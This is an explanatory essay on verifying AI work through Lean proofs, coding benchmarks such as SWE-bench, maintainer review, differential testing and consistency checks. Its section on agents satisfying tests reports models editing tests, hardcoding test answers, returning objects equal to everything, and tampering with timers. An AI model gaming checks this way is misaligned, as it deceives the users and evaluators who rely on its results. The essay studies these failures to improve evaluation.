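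Lean's kernel would have rejected a proof with that sign error. But formalising the result might not have revealed the error in the manuscript, because the model could have corrected it silently while writing the Lean version, as Astra did with the polynomial.

OpenAI claims to have proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of approximation algorithms, and to have settled a 1940s question about operator algebras. Both would be major results. An independent panel of mathematicians advised on the release but hasn't endorsed the findings, according to the International Business Times article *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

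OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. One proves the local smoothing conjecture, about how waves concentrate, which also proves the Kakeya conjecture, about how much space a needle needs to point in every direction. Another disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about the minimum time any algorithm needs to solve certain logic problems. Both have Lean proofs, according to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката*. The third concerns the mathematical foundations of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, and OpenAI has kept its 1,147-page proof private.

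| Claim by OpenAI (2026) | Public Lean proof | Outside checking reported by about the end of October |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes breakdown, with an external force | Yes | Mathematicians believe it is correct, but the paper and the Lean proof differ |
| 372 families of results | About 42% of main results | Three manuscripts withdrawn and 14 revised; no endorsement by the advisory panel |
| Local smoothing and Kakeya conjectures | Yes | Open for review |
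| Disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | Yes | Three complexity theorists are to lead a review |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory | No | A committee of five physicists has the proof and wants to be convinced that it is correct |

Anyone with a suitable computer can rerun the kernel on the public Lean files to confirm that it accepts them, without relying on OpenAI's word. Readers still have to read the formal statements or trust someone who has. Outsiders can't rerun the kernel or read the formal statements for the Yang–Mills proof.

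### Whether a theorem matters, explains anything or is new

Lean checks a proof of n + 0 = n by the same rules as a solution to a Millennium Prize problem. It doesn't measure a theorem's importance, and mathematicians don't value a theorem only for being true. They were interested in a breakdown in the Navier–Stokes equations partly because the methods might lead to a better understanding of turbulence, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University told NPR.

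So far, the proof has given mathematicians little understanding. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. "The paper is not written for humans," said Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians who tested AlphaEvolve. He thinks the 166-page manuscript could help the field after serious rewriting. The mismatch between the paper and the Lean files makes the proof harder to understand, because a reader who is stuck on a step in the paper may find a different argument in the code.

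A formal proof also doesn't show that the result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to *AI and Math State of the Art*, the model had found ten existing papers that solved them. Thomas Bloom, whose catalogue had listed the problems as open, called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation". Finding the papers was useful, but Lean's kernel would have accepted a formal version of each proof without revealing that the problem had already been solved.

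Priority can be just as hard to settle. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone of their own while rumours circulated that an AI system had proved the Unique Games Conjecture. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that some mathematicians accused OpenAI of research misconduct over the ten results from August. That charge concerns how researchers treat other people's work, so it has to be judged by people who know the field.

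## What tests settle in code

A Lean proof can establish a claim for every natural number, but software rarely comes with such a complete guarantee. Programmers usually check a program by running it on examples whose right answers they already know. Each example is a test, and a collection of tests is a test suite. A suite often runs in minutes, and nobody has to read the code.

Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, and his colleagues argue that coding is a kind of game with clear rules, well-defined goals and immediate feedback, according to NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*. They think AI systems have mastered it through extensive training on its structure and data. They are right about the feedback, which is quick, automatic and easy to repeat. But the goals are less well defined than in chess, because a test suite covers only the examples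 someone thought to include.

### A median function that passes its tests

The median of a list is the middle number after sorting. If the list has an even number of items, the median is halfway between the two in the middle. Suppose an AI agent writes this function in Python:

def median(xs): return sorted(xs)[len(xs) // 2]

It sorts the list, divides the length by two, rounds down, and returns the item at that position, counting from zero.

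| List | Right answer | Function's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 9, 1, 4, 7, 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 3 |

The function passes a test suite that contains only the first three lists, although it gets most lists of even length wrong. Adding the fourth list would catch this mistake. The function also crashes on an empty list, and catching that requires another test.

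No test suite can cover everything. A function that adds two 64-bit integers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1970 that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none.

Tests can also reject correct code. If the suite calls a function named find_median but the instructions never mentioned that name, a correct function named median will fail.

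When tests reject correct code, they mostly lower the scores of strong agents, which can make it look as if progress has stopped. Tests that accept wrong code mostly raise the scores of weak agents.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives a report of a bug or missing feature and the code as it was before the project's programmers dealt with it. The tests, which the agent can't see, come from the programmers' own solution. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved, while others check that everything else still works.

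By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tests were responsible. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems OpenAI examined had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. At least six engineers reviewed each problem.

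In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. In one problem, the task is to make a diagram tool use the type information in Python code. The tests import a helper function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a working solution that names its helper differently fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covers only a missing solution to an equation, but the original programmers had fixed two other faults at the same time, and the tests check all three fixes.

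OpenAI chose these 138 problems because its model o3 hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Unfair problems are naturally more common among those a model keeps failing, so the 59.4% share of flawed problems is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. About 82 problems were flawed, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The true share could be higher, since OpenAI didn't examine the other 362. The audit was also unlikely to find tests that accept wrong code, because models usually pass those.

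Some models passed the unfair tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these problems require an edit_only parameter that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning referred to a later version of the software that had introduced this parameter, so the model had evidently retained some information about the real solution from training. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could also reproduce parts of some original fixes.

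### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, whose longer tasks also come from the histories of real projects, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken.

An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated these, and a researcher made the final decisions, finding 200 broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken, or 34.1%. These percentages refer to the whole public set, unlike the earlier figure of 59.4%, but they assume that the 445 tasks the filter passed are sound.

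The two reviews differed most over tests that check too little. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents chose it in 4.1%. Such tests are easy to miss because an incomplete solution passes and nothing looks wrong.

*SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an audit of the entire set that found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's figures are similar if one leaves out the tasks whose tests check too little, since an agent can pass those. That leaves about 23% in the agents' review and 25% in the engineers'.

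By the time of the audit, the best model had passed 80.3% of the public tasks and failed only 144. If 249 tasks are broken, it must have passed at least 105 of them. Weak tests can explain about 69 of those passes, so it also passed at least 36 tasks with some other fault, such as a requirement that the instructions don't mention. It may have guessed these requirements from the surrounding code or known the original solution. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

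### Whether maintainers would accept the code

METR has compared test results with human review twice. In the first study, *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' programmers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the programmers' tests, which it couldn't see, in 38% of attempts (±19 percentage points).

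METR's staff then read 15 of the attempts and judged that none was ready to merge into the project's main code. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests.

| Problem | 11 attempts that failed the tests | 4 attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written by the agent | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or incorrect documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
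| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

The tests showed fairly well whether the main function worked, but passing them seems to have been only weakly related to whether the code had other problems. METR estimated that the four passing attempts needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, though this is a rough guess by people who don't maintain the projects. Four attempts are also too few to show how often passing code is usable, and both projects have unusually strict standards.

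In the second, much larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 pull requests (PRs), or proposed code changes, written by five AI models. The changes came from three projects and covered 95 of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of the changes. METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each change.

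The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions, which the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. On this scale, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 points below the test scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

The two gaps imply that the models passed the tests about 58% of the time and that the maintainers accepted about 23% of all attempts, or 33% after the adjustment. But the 68% baseline comes from only 47 human solutions, so chance could move it by about 13 points either way. The adjusted gap would be 16 points with a baseline of 55% and 30 points with a baseline of 81%. The tests were therefore very likely too generous, but the size of the gap is less certain than METR's standard error of 2.7 points suggests.

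Many of the rejected changes were poorly written or ignored the project's conventions, but some broke other code or failed to solve the problem. The models had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a change after a reviewer comments on it. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults, and doesn't claim the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so later models may do better.

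Some of the maintainers' standards may matter less if AI systems eventually maintain the code themselves. In its first study, METR thought this somewhat unlikely, because documentation and readable code generally help as a project grows. Changes that failed to fix the bug would still be inadequate, no matter who maintained the code.

METR found little sign of tests rejecting correct code. The maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests and found a valid change for only one of the 27 problems involved. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit because the two groups asked different questions. OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged particular solutions, many of which may have been wrong for other reasons. METR's sample was also small, so the true rate could be as high as 19%.

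### Agents that satisfy the tests instead of the task

If an agent can see the tests, it can write code that passes them without doing what the user wanted. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often this happens by using tests that contradict the task. In one example, the written task implies that a function should return 2 for a certain input, but the altered test requires 3. The agents' instructions gave the written task priority over the tests. An agent that follows those instructions should never pass, so every pass counts as cheating.

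GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks based on SWE-bench, but only 2.9% of those based on LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming puzzles. Some agents violated the instructions by editing the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the answer needed to pass. A few methods were more elaborate, such as counting how many times a test had called the function in order to return different answers for the same input, or returning an object that Python treats as equal to everything.

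The wording of the prompt greatly affected how often models cheated. On puzzles where two tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loose prompt and 1% with one that told it to stop and report any faulty test. With the stricter prompt, o3 still cheated 33% of the time. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but the agents then solved fewer of the original, unaltered problems. Letting models end the task by asking for human help was a better compromise for some of them, and it reduced GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%.

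An agent that changes a test in order to pass it is not always being dishonest. Phan and colleagues, who built the CheatBench tests of cheating, point out that an agent given contradictory tests can repair a test and say so. This breaks an explicit instruction, but a user who wrote a wrong test by accident might be grateful.

Agents probably cheat less when the tests are fair. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three coding agents 154 difficult LiveCodeBench problems and left most of the tests where the agents could read and edit them. In nine of the problems, the tests accepted only one of several valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. The agents wrote test answers into their code, or read them from the test file, in 9 of 27 attempts at these problems, compared with 4 of 435 at the others. Nine problems are a small sample, but the difference is too large to be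 luck. Tests that reject correct code therefore seem to encourage cheating as well, because an agent that can't pass honestly has more reason to cheat.

Evaluators can keep some tests hidden and check whether the code passes those too. Gabor and colleagues found that this mostly worked against copied answers, but in three cases Claude Code passed both the visible and the hidden tests with a shortcut that didn't solve the problem in general. Both sets of tests came from the same collection, so they had the same gaps.

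*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had agents build 30 large programs, including databases and an operating system kernel, and checked them with hidden tests that differed from the visible ones. For a database, the visible tests check each command separately, while the hidden tests combine several commands in one query. The written task requires these combinations to work, and a reference program passes both sets of tests.

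Nearly all the agents scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, but Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests. The gap tended to be larger for bigger programs. Its 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, though length explained only a modest part of the variation. Giving agents more steps to improve their code didn't reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it, as Goodhart's law would predict when the visible score is the target.

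Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking. That label is too broad, because an agent that honestly tries to build a database but combines its parts incorrectly also produces a gap. One "compiler" was a clearer case of reward hacking. A compiler should translate source code into a form a computer can run, but this one consisted of 2,900 lines that looked up memorised answers to the test inputs. The cause of the gap hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the visible score can be trusted.

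### Comparing a new program with an old one

Testing is more reliable when another program already does what the new one should do. A tester can run both on the same inputs and look for differences, a method called differential testing. Nobody has to work out the right answers beforehand, so a computer can generate as many inputs as it has time to run.

Random tests would quickly expose a median function that fails on lists of even length. If half of the randomly generated lists have an even length, the chance that 20 in a row are all odd is about one in a million. Random tests are much worse at finding rare faults. If a program fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only a 0.1% chance of finding the failure.

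Differential testing has found many faults that ordinary tests missed. By 2011, researchers at the University of Utah had used it to find more than 325 previously unknown bugs in C compilers. Their tool, Csmith, generated random programs, which they compiled with several compilers. If the compiled versions of a program behaved differently, at least one compiler had made a mistake.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a recent project that relied on an existing program at a much larger scale. AI agents translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from 535,496 lines of the programming language Zig into Rust. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, estimates that a small team would have needed a year for the rewrite, but Claude agents did it in 11 days under his supervision. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and Sumner used an early version of its Claude Fable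 5 model, so the company had an interest in the project's success.

Bun already had a test suite with about a million checks. The suite is written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so the same tests worked on the old and new versions. People had written the tests to find bugs in Bun, not to grade an AI system. The agents could also consult the old code whenever the tests didn't settle how something should behave. At least two other agents looked for mistakes in each new piece of code.

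The goal was also unusually clear, because the new version was supposed to behave like the old one. Most software work adds or changes behaviour, so the old program can't show what the new one should do.

Even in a translation, the old program isn't always right. Sumner wanted to switch to Rust because Bun kept having memory faults, such as using memory after releasing it, and a perfect copy would have kept them. Prisma, a company that uses Bun, ran the same script on both versions. The old one passed 900 MiB of memory after about 96 rounds and eventually ran out, while the new one peaked at about 118 MiB over 4,096 rounds. Differential testing would flag this difference, but a person would have to decide that the old program was at fault. That decision was easy here, but it can be difficult when two programs answer an unusual request differently.

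The test suite also didn't measure how easy the new code is to maintain. Sumner had the agents imitate the structure of the Zig code and postponed making the result look more like normal Rust until after the release. The translation added over a million lines, more than anyone could review carefully, so future programmers may find problems that no test was meant to detect.

Security is also hard to test with ordinary examples, because attackers look for inputs that nobody thought of. Bun's developers continuously run a tool that feeds the program strange inputs and watches for crashes. This works without known answers because the program should never crash, but it may miss an attack that steals data without causing one. According to a passage from Sumner's post quoted by skybrian, the team also completed 11 rounds of security review with an AI tool after adopting the new version. The number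 of rounds doesn't measure how many weaknesses remain.

### Measuring speed

Speed is one of the few qualities of a program that a clock can measure. If two programs give the same results, an evaluator can time both over many runs on the same machine to see which is faster. The times vary a little from run to run, but the test is easy to repeat, as it is for chess engines.

A speed test depends on a separate test of correctness, because a program that returns a list unsorted can run faster than one that sorts it. Any weakness in the correctness test is therefore also a weakness in the speed test.

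An agent with enough access can also tamper with the timer. Zhong and colleagues cite METR's report that models including o3 found ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as replacing the function that measured time. An evaluator can avoid this by timing the program from another process or machine that the agent can't alter.

A program's speed also depends on what it is doing. In a passage quoted by Willison, Sumner reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, started 10% faster on Linux with the Rust version of Bun. This doesn't show whether long tasks also run faster. Programmers can often make a program faster by using more memory or writing code that is harder to understand, and timing the program doesn't measure either drawback.

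### Proving that a program is correct

Formal verification can remove the main weakness of tests, that they cover only some inputs. A programmer writes a specification, which states precisely, in logic, what the program must do. A proof checker then confirms a proof that the program meets the specification for every possible input. For the median function, the proof would fail for lists of even length, whether or not anyone had thought to test one.

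Rust's compiler automatically rejects code that could use memory after releasing it, unless the programmer has marked the code as "unsafe", which allows some operations the compiler can't check. Bun needs unsafe code partly because it works with libraries written in C. In one case, the new Bun code released memory while a C library was still using it. The compiler accepted the code, but one of the reviewing agents caught the mistake.

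Full verification requires much more work. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a proof for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of C. The proof took about 200,000 lines. At the same ratio, a proof for Bun would take over 12 million. AI systems that write proofs could greatly reduce this work, but someone would still need to specify everything Bun does and check that the specification is right.

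A specification can leave out something obvious, just as a formal statement in Lean can differ from the theorem a mathematician had in mind. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

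Verification also depends on assumptions about the compiler and the hardware, and it proves a program secure only against the attacks that the specification rules out. A verified program can still be slow or almost unreadable unless someone has specified and proved otherwise, and nobody has a precise definition of readable code.

A proof also doesn't show that anyone needed the program. If a company asks for its employees' median salary when its shareholders want the average, an agent can write a median function that is correct for every list and still give the shareholders the wrong figure. The company may notice only when a shareholder asks why the number doesn't match the payroll.

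## Finding errors without knowing the right answer

A consistency check tests an AI system by comparing several of its answers that must agree if all are correct. It can reveal an error without the evaluator knowing the right answer, just as a shareholder can find a problem by noticing that a salary figure doesn't match the payroll. At least one of the two figures must be wrong or mean something other than the shareholder thought.

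Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed such checks for systems that are better at a task than the people testing them. In their notation, P is a known relation between questions, Q is the relation that the right answers must then have, and f(x) is the system's answer to question x. The system is consistent if

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

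The tester has to know P and Q, but none of the right answers.

### Chess engines that contradict themselves

The chess engine Leela evaluates a position by estimating the result for the player to move, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The rules of chess imply that some pairs of positions must have the same value. If a player has only one legal move, for example, making it can't change who should win. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela on four of these relationships. They used 400,000 positions from master games for three of the tests and generated 200,000 positions without pawns for the fourth. Leela searched 400 positions, or nodes, per evaluation, which is enough for it to play better than any human.

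| What should leave the evaluation unchanged | Differs by more than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the engine's own recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Exchanging White's and Black's positions | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, occurring in about 120 of 400,000 positions (0.03%). In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move let White force checkmate. Even a beginner can see that these two estimates contradict each other.

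More search reduced the contradictions, but slowly. When Leela searched one node, playing its recommended move changed the evaluation by more than 0.5 in 3.2% of positions. With 100 nodes, this fell to 0.07%. Going from 400 nodes to 3,200 reduced the number of contradictions by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of the contradiction.

Fluri and colleagues also tested two versions of Stockfish 15.1, one with a neural network and one with an older evaluation function written by hand. They set the search limits so that each version was about as strong as Leela with 400 nodes. The neural network version had more contradictions above 0.75 on all four checks. On rotated and reflected boards, for example, it had them in 0.8% of positions, compared with 0.2% for the older version. Two engines with nearly the same rating can therefore differ in how often they make this kind of error. (Leela's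 rate was 0.02%, but Stockfish reports certain wins more readily, so its figures aren't comparable with Leela's.)

Random testing is inefficient when errors are this rare, so for the rotated boards the researchers also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered and combined the positions that had produced the largest contradictions. With Leela searching 1,600 nodes, the algorithm raised the share of positions with contradictions above 0.5 from 0.05% under random testing to between 0.2% and 0.5%. But boards with eight pieces and no pawns are rare in master games, so Leela would lose few points to these errors.

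### How large the error must be

Suppose two answers, a and b, should be equal but differ by d. Whatever the right answer t is, the two errors must add up to at least the gap between the answers:

|a − t| + |b − t| ≥ |a − b| = d

Equivalent positions have the same correct evaluation, so if an engine's evaluations of two such positions differ by d, at least one is wrong by d/2 or more. For example, if two of Leela's evaluations differ by 0.5, at least one is off by at least 0.25.

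The same reasoning works for probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.60 and gives 0.55 to the event not happening. The second forecast implies a probability of 0.45 for the event, so the two differ by 0.15 and at least one must be off by 0.075 or more. If the right probability is 0.525, both are off by 0.075. If it is 0.90, the errors are 0.30 and 0.45. The check therefore gives a minimum for the larger error but no maximum, and it doesn't show which forecast is worse.

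With more than two alternatives, at least one forecast must be off by at least the excess over 100% divided by the number of forecasts. If a forecaster gives each of four candidates in an election a 40% chance of winning, the total is 160%, which is 60 percentage points too high, so at least one forecast is off by at least 15 percentage points.

### Forecasts and legal decisions

Fluri and colleagues tested AI systems in chess, forecasting and legal decisions. The systems were stronger than people only in chess. The researchers chose the other two areas because the right answer there is unknown or disputed. For forecasting, they asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 about future events and then asked related questions, such as the same question negated, reworded or with a later date. They used the median of several runs to reduce the effect of chance. They measured each contradiction on a scale from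 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

| Check | Sets of questions | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation sum to 1 | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Four wordings of a question get the same answer | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities such as sporting records change in only one direction | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

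GPT-4 was much more consistent on the three simpler checks but only slightly better on the last, Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues suggest that more complicated checks might keep exposing errors as models improve. They may be right, but the 58.8% isn't comparable with the other figures, because the score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the difference between the two sides. A difference of just over 0.04 therefore counts as a strong violation, so forecasts that imply 0.45 on one side and 0.40 on the other would fail.

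Checks are also more reliable in chess than in ordinary language, because the rules guarantee that the two positions being compared are equivalent. In one of the paper's examples, a question about "at least 100 deaths" in a conflict is paraphrased as one about "no less than 100 casualties". Casualties often include the wounded, so a forecaster could reasonably give the second question a higher probability. The researchers checked the paraphrases by hand but acknowledge that they may have missed some that weren't equivalent.

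In the legal tests, GPT-3.5-turbo judged from the criminal records of 1,560 real suspects whether each should get bail. It also judged ten altered versions of each record, some better and some worse. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. Lawyers may disagree about whether a suspect should get bail, but hardly anyone would say that an additional crime should improve the suspect's chances.

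Another legal test used a small model that predicts whether a case involves a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact changed the verdict only when the model had been close to undecided. Rewording the fact the model gave most weight to reversed half of the "no violation" verdicts, but only 7% of the "violation" verdicts. Testers who can look inside a model may therefore find contradictions that random tests would miss.

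### Whether consistent forecasters are accurate

A forecaster that answers 50% to every question never contradicts itself on an event and its negation, or on two wordings of the same question. An engine that gave every chess position a value of 0 would pass all four chess checks. Passing therefore doesn't show that a system is right, but consistency might still be a useful sign of accuracy among systems built to answer well.

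*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) tested this with ten checks and measured contradictions by how much money a bettor could make from them. A bettor could sell the forecaster from the earlier example one ticket for $0.60 that pays $1 if the event happens, and another for $0.55 that pays $1 if it doesn't. The bettor collects $1.15 and has to pay out exactly $1, so the profit is 15 cents whatever happens.

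Their actual measure assumes a market whose prices move as the bettor trades. For a forecast p of an event and q of its negation, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

Forecasts of 0.50 and 0.60, which should total 1 but total 1.10, score about 0.010, and a score of 0.01 or more counts as a failure. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 are also off by 0.10, with a total of 0.90, but they score 0.057. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1, where a small change in probability can mean a large change in the odds.

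The researchers compared these scores with the forecasters' accuracy on questions that had since been settled. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. A positive correlation in the table means that forecasters with fewer contradictions tended to be more accurate.

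| Check | Correlation, prediction-market questions | Correlation, questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A and B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| An event and its negation sum to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A or B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

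The checks on conditional probabilities predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions, so the 0.92 probably isn't just the luckiest of many results. The combined score is less impressive. The models' error rates on the MMLU exam questions, which don't test consistency, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38. Much of the correlation between consistency and accuracy may mean only that better models do better at everything, as Paleka and colleagues partly acknowledge. They also tested few forecasters and left out those that did worse than guessing.

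OpenAI's o1-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering, failed more than half of the negation checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), however, reports that most language models correctly handle mutually exclusive alternatives and events that imply one another. The two findings needn't conflict, because understanding how two events are related is easier than giving matching answers in separate conversations.

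### Training a forecaster to pass

Developers could also use consistency checks in training, but Goodhart's law would then apply, and a model could learn to pass the checks without becoming more reliable. Fluri and colleagues tried a mild version by telling GPT-4 to work out the negation of each question before answering. Strong contradictions on the negation check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. The improvement clearly didn't spread to paraphrases, where strong contradictions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, although that rise was only about five questions and could be chance.

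Paleka and colleagues built a program that asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions, adjusted the answers to make them consistent with each other, and returned the adjusted forecast. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but neither their accuracy nor their performance on other checks reliably improved.

More recent forecasters still contradict themselves. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), by Yuan, Alur and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Bridgewater AIA Labs, tested GPT-5.1 with news search on 1,587 questions published between May and July 2026. Its squared error on pairs of an event and its negation was 0.047, equivalent to two probabilities that sum to about 1.22 instead of 1. The researchers also compared several ways of correcting the forecasts. In the table, negative numbers are improvements.

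| Method | Brier score | Contradictions in sums that should equal 1 | Contradictions between events that imply one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the forecasts to a nearby consistent set | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| A language model without special training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| A model trained on past outcomes and consistency | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |

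Neither of the two methods that removed every contradiction improved accuracy much, and one reduced it. The trained model, the much smaller Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, read GPT-5.1's reasoning on all the related questions before revising the forecasts. Without that reasoning, its improvement in the Brier score fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. The reasons for the differences between forecasts were evidently more useful to the model than the size of those differences.

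Reinforcement learning on the outcomes of forecasts can also make the forecasts more consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a finding that such training reduced contradictions on the benchmark by Paleka and colleagues. This is expected because correct forecasts must agree with each other, although consistent forecasts can still all be wrong.

Consistency checks are most useful when outcomes are far in the future. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks on questions about events up to 2028. A tester can run these checks today and treat a contradiction between answers as evidence of an error, without waiting to learn what happens.

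### Rating world champions by their moves

Leela's estimate fell from 68% to 0% after the move it recommended was played. The later estimate was more accurate because the search had started one move closer to the checkmate. A chess engine that looks further ahead can therefore grade the moves of a player who didn't look as far, without waiting for the game to end.

Guid and Bratko (2006), in *Computers choose*, used this to compare the fourteen world champions from Wilhelm Steinitz to Vladimir Kramnik. Many of them never met, so game results alone couldn't settle the question. The chess program Crafty evaluated over 37,000 positions from championship matches. A champion's score was the average of

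evaluation of Crafty's preferred move − evaluation of the move played

A lower score is better. José Raúl Capablanca came first, partly because he tended to reach simple positions where mistakes are less likely. When Guid and Bratko estimated how the champions would have done in equally complex positions, Kramnik came first.

Many readers objected that Crafty, with a rating of about 2620, was weaker than the players it was grading. Guid and Bratko had argued that small errors in its evaluations would cancel out over thousands of positions. They later tested this in *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* by varying how far Crafty looked ahead and repeating the analysis with three stronger programs. The programs often disagreed about individual positions. In one position from a 1914 game between Emanuel Lasker and Capablanca, ten programs or versions gave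 evaluations between −0.35 and +0.20 pawns. But Capablanca always scored better than Max Euwe, and Euwe better than Steinitz, even when the programs looked only a few moves ahead.

Comparisons between closely matched players did depend on the program. Crafty put Anatoly Karpov ahead of Garry Kasparov at every search depth, while Rybka 3 put Kasparov ahead. Bobby Fischer did much better with Rybka 3 than with Crafty. An engine may score players higher when their style resembles its own, and analyzing more positions won't remove that bias. *Chess Performance Benchmarking* adds that evaluations don't necessarily settle on one value as an engine searches deeper.

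A weak grader probably works here because even a program like Crafty can easily detect many human errors. Crafty would be much worse at grading a modern engine, since most disagreements between the two would be Crafty's mistakes.

Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, compared this kind of grading with ratings from actual games. The engine Rybka 3 evaluated up to 50 possible moves in each position, not just its top-ranked move and the one played. The researchers grouped games by the players' Elo ratings and calculated the average error per move, after adjusting for positions where one side was well ahead.

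| Players' Elo rating (games from 2006 to 2009) | Average error per move |
|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.056 |
| 2500 | 0.071 |
| 2300 | 0.088 |
| 2000 | 0.115 |
| 1600 | 0.137 |

They also fitted a model of how players choose. If a move is worse than the best one by δ, it gets a weight y, and its probability p follows from the best move's probability p₀:

y = e^(−(δ/s)^c)

p = p₀^(1/y)

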